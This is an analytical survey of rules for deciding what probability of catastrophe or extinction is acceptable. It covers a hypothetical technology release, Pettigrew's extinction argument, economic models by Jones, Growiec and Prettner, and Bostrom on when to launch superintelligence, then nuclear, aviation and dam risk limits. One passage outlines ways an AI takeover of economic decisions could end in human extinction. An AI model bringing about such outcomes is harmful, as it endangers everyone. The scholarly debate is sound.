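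A cap on risk is easy to check and hard to argue away, which is useful when the people estimating the risk want to go ahead. But a cap of 1 in 100,000 forbids a risk of 1.01 in 100,000 however large the benefit, while a risk of 0.99 in 100,000 might be acceptable for a modest benefit.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. The worst outcome is extinction if the laboratory releases the technology and 4 million deaths if it refuses, so under maximin it must refuse, even if the risk of extinction were one in 10¹⁰⁰. But if anything else, such as an asteroid, could also cause extinction, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

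A milder version applies the same pessimism to the estimates instead of the outcomes. The laboratory assumes that the worst credible estimate is correct and then compares expected deaths. If that estimate is one in a thousand, the technology would cause 8 million expected deaths to save 4 million lives, so the laboratory should refuse. The rule is reasonable if the engineers have no idea how likely the pessimistic estimate is to be right. But if they think it has only a 10% chance of being right, the rule makes them ignore what they know. It also gives great power to whoever decides which estimates are credible, because a single expert who says "one in ten" can be enough to make the laboratory refuse.

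The precautionary principle has no single agreed formula. Under a weak form, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing about a serious danger. Anyone who maximises expected utility can accept this. Under the strict form that Taleb and colleagues defend for risks of global ruin, whoever wants to go ahead must show with near certainty that it is safe. The laboratory's engineers could not show this while they still thought there was a 10% chance that they had missed something. Weitzman describes the dismal theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations with a potentially unlimited downside. The theorem gives the principle a basis in expected utility theory, but only when the theorem's conditions hold.

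Strict precaution is easiest to defend when refusing does little harm. Here, refusing means losing 4 million lives, and a planner who required the same proof of safety for refusing would have to reject that option too. Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* offers an alternative that would give similar advice in many cases but would also account for the downsides of precautions.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

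That alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, a theory Buchak developed in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. As Buchak (2017) explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, it adds attitudes to risk to the probabilities and utilities of the standard theory. We list the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and calculate

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

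Here p₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, and p₃ the chance of getting at least u₃. The person is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, and the formula adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its probability. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which counts a 50% chance of an improvement at only a quarter of its full value.

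In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble averages 50 species, but if she squares probabilities it is worth only 25 to her, so she should choose the certain 49.

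The laboratory's worst outcome is the loss of 8 billion lives, and it has a probability of 1 − p of avoiding that loss and saving 4 million more lives. Squaring 1 − p gives approximately 1 − 2p when p is small, so the laboratory should treat a tiny risk of extinction as if it were twice as large. This lowers the break-even probability from one in 2,000 to one in 4,000. At an average risk of one in 10,000, the laboratory should still go ahead. To reverse that decision, r would have to raise probabilities to about the fifth power, and a birdwatcher that cautious would value an even chance of seeing 100 species no more than the certainty of seeing three.

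Risk-weighting therefore does surprisingly little to limit very small risks of disaster. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, it also doesn't stop huge losses from dominating the decision. If the laboratory counts future people, its break-even probability falls only from one in 25 billion to one in 50 billion.

Small chances of a very good outcome get much less weight. When r squares probabilities, a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome gets a weight of one in a trillion. An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Easwaran (2026) adapts this feature in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

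### Caution as an argument for extinction

Pettigrew uses this asymmetry to challenge longtermists, who prioritize making the distant future go well. His model has four possible futures, two of which are long, with 10 billion people alive at a time for a billion years. One unit of value is one year of extremely happy life for one person.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
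| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so survival has a much higher expected utility than extinction. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 makes the other three futures slightly more likely and adds about a billion years of extremely happy life on average.

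Now suppose r raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring them. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight shrinks from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight grows from one in 10 million to about one in 7 million, almost five times the weight of the happy future. Since preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, a cautious person who accepts the model should prefer to bring about a peaceful end to humanity.

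Pettigrew argues that even people who aren't cautious themselves should accept this. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five would want to continue and three to turn back, but their leader has no time to ask. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. He doesn't conclude that we should hasten extinction. Many readers will take the result as evidence against the model's utilitarian values, and Pettigrew leaves open whether they are right.

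The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the miserable future had a probability of one in a billion and the power were still 1.5, it would no longer outweigh the happy one. Nobody has a good way to tell a probability of one in 10 million from one in a billion.

Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh replied in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (*The Monist*, 2024). They doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. They suggest that the leader should turn back because people should avoid exposing others to serious harm without consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

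They add that future people's attitudes to risk can depend on our choices. Suppose a child born to you now would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious, while a different child born ten years later would be sure of a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. If you have the first child, that child's caution implies that you should have waited, but if you wait, the second child's love of risk implies that you shouldn't have.

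Their most practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. If both would reduce the risk of such a future equally, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, however cautious one is. People who fear permanent tyranny, for example, could work against tyranny. Nearly everyone would also refuse voluntary extinction, so anyone trying to bring it about would probably need something like war or engineered disease, which could easily leave survivors in the kind of misery the attempt was meant to prevent. This seems a convincing reply to the practical proposal, but it doesn't refute Pettigrew's theoretical point that a cautious rule does not automatically favour survival if some outcomes are worse than extinction.

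### The value of waiting

So far, these rules have compared releasing the technology with refusing it forever, but the laboratory could also wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices such as developing a wild area, which people can postpone but can't undo. They showed that if people expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, even for a planner who isn't risk-averse.

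Suppose a year of research would reveal for certain whether the engineers have missed something. There is a 10% chance that they have, in which case the laboratory would learn not to go ahead and would avoid 8 million expected deaths at the cost of 4 million lives saved. The research is therefore worth

0.1 × (8 million − 4 million) = 400,000 lives.

The year's delay means 400,000 fewer lives saved, but only in the 90% of cases where the laboratory would go on to release the technology, so the expected loss is 360,000 lives. Waiting a year is slightly better than releasing the technology now, although releasing it now is much better than never releasing it. Waiting two years for the same information would not be worthwhile, because the expected loss would be 720,000 lives.

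Waiting is valuable only if it might change the decision, so a year's delay without any research would not help. If the research had only a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw, waiting a year would save an expected 200,000 lives but lose 380,000, so the laboratory should release the technology immediately.

It also matters which choice is hard to reverse. Critics of the dismal theorem, including Nordhaus, argued that governments could watch how the climate responds and correct course if necessary. Weitzman replied that about 70% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after 10 years, 35% after 100 years and 20% after 1,000. Waiting for better information about a new technology usually means not releasing it, which keeps the choice open, whereas waiting for better information about the climate means continuing to emit, which is irreversible.

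Risk-weighting can undermine the case for waiting. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilisations have a 70% chance of becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of becoming miserable, worth −100 each. Both will turn out the same way. If r squares probabilities, this gamble is worth −2 on one planet, so a cautious planner would rather have no civilisation there. The planner can end civilisation on this planet now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of allowing the planner to prevent civilisation on both. Ending it now is worth −2, but waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting offers a chance to avoid a gamble the planner considers unacceptable. This is because waiting adds a middling outcome, no civilisation on either planet, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

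### Verdicts on the release

The table applies each rule to the laboratory's choice in three situations. In the middle one, the engineers think there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in a thousand.

| Rule | The risk is one in a million | The engineers are unsure | The risk is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among people now alive | Release | Release | Refuse |
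| Expected lives lost, including 10¹⁷ future people | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Expected utility with no limit on the possible loss | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Upper limit on badness, n/(n + 1), including future people | Release | Release | Release |
| Ignore risks below one in 100,000, including future people | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cap of one in 100,000, then expected deaths among people now alive | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
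| Worst credible estimate, people now alive | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maximin, if nothing else could cause extinction | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strict precautionary principle | Refuse, unless one in a million counts as near certainty of safety | Refuse | Refuse |
| Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², people now alive | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Expected deaths among people now alive, with a year of conclusive research available | Release | Wait | Refuse |

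## Economic models that calculate an acceptable probability of extinction

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Other people could just as sincerely say 0.001% or 20%, and it is hard to see how they could resolve the disagreement by argument. Several economists and philosophers have instead tried to calculate an acceptable risk, partly from ordinary choices such as how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. Their answers range from zero to more than 99%, mostly because they differ on what they count as AI's benefit and whose future they count as lost.

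### Growth against survival

The 2023 model by Jones, which a journal published in 2024, contains a single decision, which is how long to use a dangerous AI. Each year of use makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT), and consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). To keep the problem simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. If death has a utility of zero, the planner should choose T to maximise

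e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T. One more year of AI risks losing δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times the utility of being alive. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

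The left-hand side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about 6 for the average American today. The right-hand side is the growth AI brings per unit of risk. If AI brings 10% growth a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction, the ratio is 10, which is above 6, so the planner should use AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

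How soon that happens depends on gamma, the measure of risk aversion. With a gamma of 1, or log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. With a gamma of 2, the value is 7 times that factor, minus 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| Gamma | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
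|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never start, whatever the value of gamma. This conclusion holds for any annual risk above about 1.7%. Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up", and nobody can measure such a risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

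Under log utility, halving the annual risk from AI to 0.5% would lead the planner to accept a larger total risk of extinction. The planner would use AI for 140 years, by which time consumption would have multiplied more than a million times and the total risk would be 50%. With a gamma of 2, the same change raises the total risk only from about 4% to about 5%, because people soon have little to gain from more consumption.

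Rich people should accept less risk from the same AI than poor people. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would want to start using AI at any annual risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, and would refuse any annual risk above about 0.8%. These thresholds assume that growth raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, which a poor person might reasonably doubt.

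### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk of extinction occurs at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. The death rate either stays at 1% or halves, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is better than never having it.

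| Gamma | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2, infinite consumption adds little utility, because the average American already has six-sevenths of the most that consumption can give. Ordinary growth would provide half of the remaining seventh anyway, once we discount the future, so the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most one in fourteen (7.1%) in exchange for infinite consumption. When gamma is exactly 1, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a gamma above 1.

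Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption does. In the model, discounting reduces the value of the future by 1% a year and the death rate reduces it by another 1%, so a lifetime is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone who cared only about length of life would therefore accept an extinction risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Extra consumption adds only a few percentage points to the figures in the table. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the benefit of longer life does not shrink as people get richer.

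A planner who cares more about the distant future should accept less risk if AI only makes people richer, but more if AI also halves the death rate. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, lowering the discount rate (after allowing for births) from 1% to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% in the first case and raises it from 30% to 91% in the second. One reason for the increase is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He therefore gives another example in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. If AI doubles that time for all future generations, a planner who doesn't discount should accept a 50% risk.

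The 50% figure depends on there being no other way to lengthen lives. If future generations could get the same benefit a century later from safer AI or ordinary medicine, they would gain little from a gamble today and would still lose everything if it failed. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk further. He also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and expects people who disagree to want stricter limits.

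### A more cautious calculation

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, analyse what happens if AI takes over most economic and political decisions. In the best case, AI shares human goals and economic growth rises towards the historical growth rate of computing power, 20–30% a year. They also describe several ways a takeover could end badly. AI might ignore people entirely, supply most of what they need but leave out something essential, such as fresh water, or produce something lethal. Even AI that begins with good aims might fail to notice the mounting side effects of rapid growth, or stop working once nobody else can run the economy.

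Some of these disasters would come decades after the takeover. If a planner discounts the future, the economic growth in those decades could outweigh the loss from a later extinction, even if that extinction were certain. If the planner doesn't discount at all, humanity's survival forever has infinite value, and no amount of temporary wealth can make up for losing it.

Utility in this model depends only on consumption. With a gamma of 2, it is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. Someone with ten times the minimum has a utility of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, so even limitless wealth would be worth at most a 10% risk of immediate death. For someone with twenty times the minimum, the limit would be 5%.

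Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner should spend heavily to prevent extinction even if the risk is low, and should often prefer not to develop such AI if nobody can eliminate the risk. The second conclusion can change if utility has no upper limit, as with log utility, but the planner would still pay a great deal for safety. In Jones's second model, much higher risks could pass the same test if AI also made people live much longer.

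### Surgery for everyone alive

Bostrom makes length of life the main benefit. The world's life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and half of all people are younger than their early thirties, so he gives the average person 40 more years. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

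(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, as for the patient considering an operation. Bostrom also allows life to get better. If each year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year now, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%, and if it were worth ten times as much, to 99.7% and 93%.

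The 97% depends heavily on the discount rate, because nearly all the extra years are centuries away. With an annual death rate of 0.025 and a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of average remaining life are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years. At the same discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years. The table adds further assumptions one at a time, ending with the combination that Bostrom uses in most of his later calculations.

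| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---:|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 72% |
| The same, with a gamma of 0.26 for years of life | 61% |

A gamma of 0.26 represents mild caution. Raising it to 0.8 in the last row would lower the break-even risk to about 23%. So a person can accept Bostrom's whole approach, including 1,400 years of healthy life, and still refuse a 25% risk.

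### How long to wait

A patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, and Bostrom treats superintelligence in the same way. Suppose the risk of a launch is now p and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Waiting a little longer saves people at a rate of r × p. Meanwhile they die of other causes at the present rate m₀, or 2.5% a year, and those who die lose the chance, 1 − p, that a launch today would have given them 1,400 years. After a small correction for the low death rate m₁ that follows a success, the two sides balance when

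p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

At any higher risk it is better to wait, and at any lower risk it is better to launch.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Launch when the risk is below | Best wait if it starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
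| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Launching early makes sense if progress on safety is very slow, because waiting would achieve little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. Uncomfortably, this implies that if researchers learn almost nothing about making superintelligence safe, people should accept a 50% chance of extinction immediately, because most people would otherwise die of old age before the odds improved.

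Discounting changes that advice. If the risk falls by 1% a year and people discount the future at 3%, they should launch only once the risk is below 37%, which means waiting 29 years if it starts at 50%. The effect can reverse if life after a launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people want the improvement soon. If life would be twice as good and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. Risk aversion lengthens the wait. At a 3% discount rate, a risk-aversion parameter (gamma) of 0.26 extends it from 6.7 years to 8.4, when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

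### A short pause before the launch

Safety research might speed up once researchers can study a finished system. Bostrom models a superintelligence that will be ready in five years, with the risk of launching it falling by 5% a year until then. Once it is ready, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for three and a half months, then 25% for a year, then 5%, and eventually 2%. The first 16 months of waiting nearly halve the risk and bring much of the benefit. If today's launch risk is 5%, the best pause after the system is ready is about four months. At 20% it is nine months, and at 50% it is the full 16 months.

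If people could also hurry through the first five years, most of them should. At a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for the same 16 months, launching five years earlier than in the original plan. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, in which researchers learn faster from a finished system than from its predecessors. Without that burst, they would have no special reason to hurry towards the pause.

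Tests could make the pause more useful. In one version of the model, the initial risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and nobody knows which. Researchers repeatedly run a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence about whether the risk is nearer 10% or 20%, but repeated failures are a clear warning. In a scenario where the system takes five years to build, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by two years. Tests help only if whoever controls the launch will act on a bad result.

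Bostrom also lists ways for a pause to go badly. It might come too early, so that people lose patience before it would be most useful, or it might push the work towards careless developers and secret military projects. Computers might keep improving in the meantime, causing a sudden leap when the pause ended. He most favours a pause in which a leading company uses up its lead by working on safety, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says any such lead is currently only a few months, shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his model. A pause of 16 months would probably need an agreement or a government order, and he thinks both carry greater dangers.

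### Who should want an early launch

The rule for waiting uses the average person's death rate, but death rates vary greatly. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. Someone expected to live another 10 years should want a launch when the risk is 48%, about four months from now. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%, and will almost certainly live to see that launch, though an old person may not.

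Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch. Poor people have less to lose if their present lives are hard, and they tend to die sooner. This is consistent with Jones's calculation for people on low incomes. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore prefer an earlier launch than someone who counts everyone equally.

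Some people believe that about 70 years make a full life and that later years add little. On this view, fairness would favour waiting, because the old would have little to gain or lose while the young could lose decades they are due. Bostrom thinks this belief confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their relatives and other representatives underestimated how much they wanted to live.

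The argument about the poor is weaker than the argument about the old. Everyone in the model receives the 1,400 years, and a reader of the paper asked whether that was likely. If a poor person has only a 10% chance of receiving the treatment after a successful launch, their expected lifespan in that case falls from 1,400 years to 176, and their break-even risk falls from 97% to 77%. They would also have good reason to wait until somebody had decided who would get the treatment.

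People's wishes may also differ from their narrow interests because they care about others. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, although Bostrom points out that her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. He expects such concerns to roughly cancel out.

### The same rule for humanity

Among the earlier work that Bostrom reviews is a simpler timing model, published by Binder in 2021, in which the only aim is for humanity to survive and reach a safe superintelligence. Humanity faces a background risk of extinction m each year from other causes, and the risk of a launch, p, falls at a rate r. The chance of success from launching at time t is e^(−mt) × (1 − p). Waiting reduces the first factor and raises the second, and the best moment to launch is when

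p = m / (m + r).

This rule is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the annual chance that humanity dies out instead of the annual chance that a person dies. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk is about 1%. At the same rate of decline, a person with a 2.5% annual chance of dying, who cared only about their own survival, would launch at about 20%. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch at about 9%. Self-interested people and governments will therefore accept much more risk than is best for humanity, even if they agree on every fact.

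If the launch risk is 20% today, launching now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting 30 years, until the risk is 1%, raises that chance to about 96%, after accounting for the danger from other causes in the meantime. But at Bostrom's death rate, more than half of the people now alive would have died by then.

The model also implies that sharing a safety method could backfire. Suppose the method cuts the risk from 25% to 15%. That is low enough for the self-interested person to launch today, but still 15 times the level acceptable for humanity. Without the method, that person would have waited, giving others more time to prevent the launch.

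We can also add future people directly to the choice between launching now and never. Let F be the number of years of future people's lives at stake for each person now alive. If superintelligence would lengthen only the lives of people now alive, the launch is worthwhile when

(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F,

so the break-even risk is 1,360 / (1,400 + F).

| Future life-years counted per living person | Break-even risk |
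|---:|---:|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 14,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 0.14% |
| 1 billion | About 1 in 735,000 |

The last row corresponds to Parfit's billion years at today's population. If superintelligence also made every future life twice as good, the limit would stay at about 50% however many future people we counted, because the gain would grow along with the loss. But future people could usually get the same benefit from a later, safer launch, so the rule for waiting is a better guide to their interests. *Astronomical Waste* used the same reasoning to justify delays of millions of years.

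Even a small concern for future people can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best plan for people now alive is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%, which gives them an average remaining lifespan of about 910 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that lifespan for future people, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

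### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It covers only the interests of people now alive, and he left the impersonal view for future work. When a reader attributed to him the view that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this description would be highly misleading. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, and it leaves out fairness and people's caution about their own lives. In another reply, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible ethics.

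The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a form of deniability. He argues that an author who publishes the calculation that favours haste, and postpones the one that would probably favour caution, is responsible for that choice, particularly if politicians might act on the published calculation. Bostrom replied to similar complaints that philosophers routinely work out what follows from one theory at a time, and that his own earlier papers had done so for the impersonal view. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but a weaker defence of its abstract, which likens superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition. The comparison fits only people now alive, because humanity as a whole does not have a fatal condition.

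Several readers objected that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to have children, or want the world to continue, and a person-affecting view can count those wishes. Bostrom answered that voters and governments act much more as if they valued present citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. His critics agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critics' argument is stronger, because the table above shows that even a modest concern for future people makes a large difference.

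Another reader discussed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also represent the expected share of the population that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But it leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse.

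Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected results are the same. His second answer was that the lottery leaves people with extremely unequal lives, whereas in the gamble they all share one fate. Fleurbaey's ex post rule supports the second answer, so someone who accepts the rule can reject the lottery without rejecting the gamble. But the rule doesn't address the loss of future generations, which was the reader's main point.

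The timing model would not postpone a launch forever, because the risk falls over time while the level of risk at which people should launch stays the same. The same reader suspected otherwise, reasoning that if the model favours a three-year wait today, it might favour another three-year wait next year if the population then has the same life expectancy. Bostrom does worry that a launch could be delayed endlessly if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, because each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

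Other readers doubted that the choice was between superintelligence and death at the usual age, because medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting much longer to launch. In one scenario, with a system that is ready immediately and has an 80% launch risk, the best wait rises from 6 years to 18 if other medicine has already lowered death rates as far as superintelligence would. He includes such breakthroughs only as a variation and does not estimate how likely they are, so his main results look more urgent than an average over the possibilities would.

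A failed launch may also have worse results than extinction. Suppose half of all failures killed everyone painlessly, and the other half left people in misery as bad as 1,400 years of healthy life would be good. The break-even risk of failure would then fall from 97% to 65%. But Bostrom points out that some people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, which would raise the acceptable risk of launching one.

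Haggstrom thinks the calculation fails to describe what people want. He predicts that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of death in an AI disaster they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject even 1% and wonder about the questioner's sanity. One could reply that they are confused about their own interests, but he regards that as a form of paternalism that might kill everyone. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he considers excessive, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

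## Limits set for aircraft, reactors, dams and other hazards

Haggstrom's demand that the public have a say has a precedent in nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had run the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in England, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk and base them on public opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if people will live with it for the sake of a benefit while expecting someone to keep reducing it, and "acceptable" if they would take it more or less as it is.

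### Limits for one person

HSE based its limits on risks people already ran. It set the upper limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, because that was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. HSE made the limit ten times stricter for people living near a plant, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the risk of dying in a traffic accident. It considered further spending on safety usually unreasonable once the risk fell below 1 in a million a year, about the risk of being electrocuted at home.

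These limits are fairly loose. When HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended them to other industries in 2001, the actual risk was about 1 in 13,000 a year in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction. For new nuclear power stations, HSE had already adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public, partly because builders could meet it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British reactors, keeps the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million in a draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

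The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also compared reactors with everyday dangers. Under its 1986 safety goal, a reactor should raise a nearby resident's risks of accidental death and fatal cancer by no more than 0.1% each. At the death rates of the time, that meant an added risk of about one in 2 million a year for accidents and one in 500,000 for cancer. Many in the industry had wanted a limit of 1%. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators, unlike those in most industries, use risk limits like these to decide which safety measures to require.

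An earlier American proposal compared reactors with coal plants. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. They proposed that a reactor producing the same electricity should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. This approach accounts for the risk of rejecting reactors, since a country that did so would probably burn more coal.

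### Aircraft, dams and rockets

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft failures by severity in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers. A catastrophic failure would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. A failure that might kill or seriously injure a few passengers is allowed to be a hundred times more likely. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable the part is.

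The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and that faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight-hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight-hours.

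One in a billion is thus a less extreme standard than it sounds. If each of the 100 failures were exactly as likely as the limit allows, passengers on a ten-hour flight would have a one-in-a-million risk of such an accident, and a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have about five a year. The FAA does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate. A manufacturer also cannot satisfy the rule by calculation alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

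Dam owners have to consider how many people live downstream. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the American West, sees a stronger case for reducing risk once a dam's annual chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000 or its expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. A dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people reaches the second limit when its annual chance of failure is 1 in a million.

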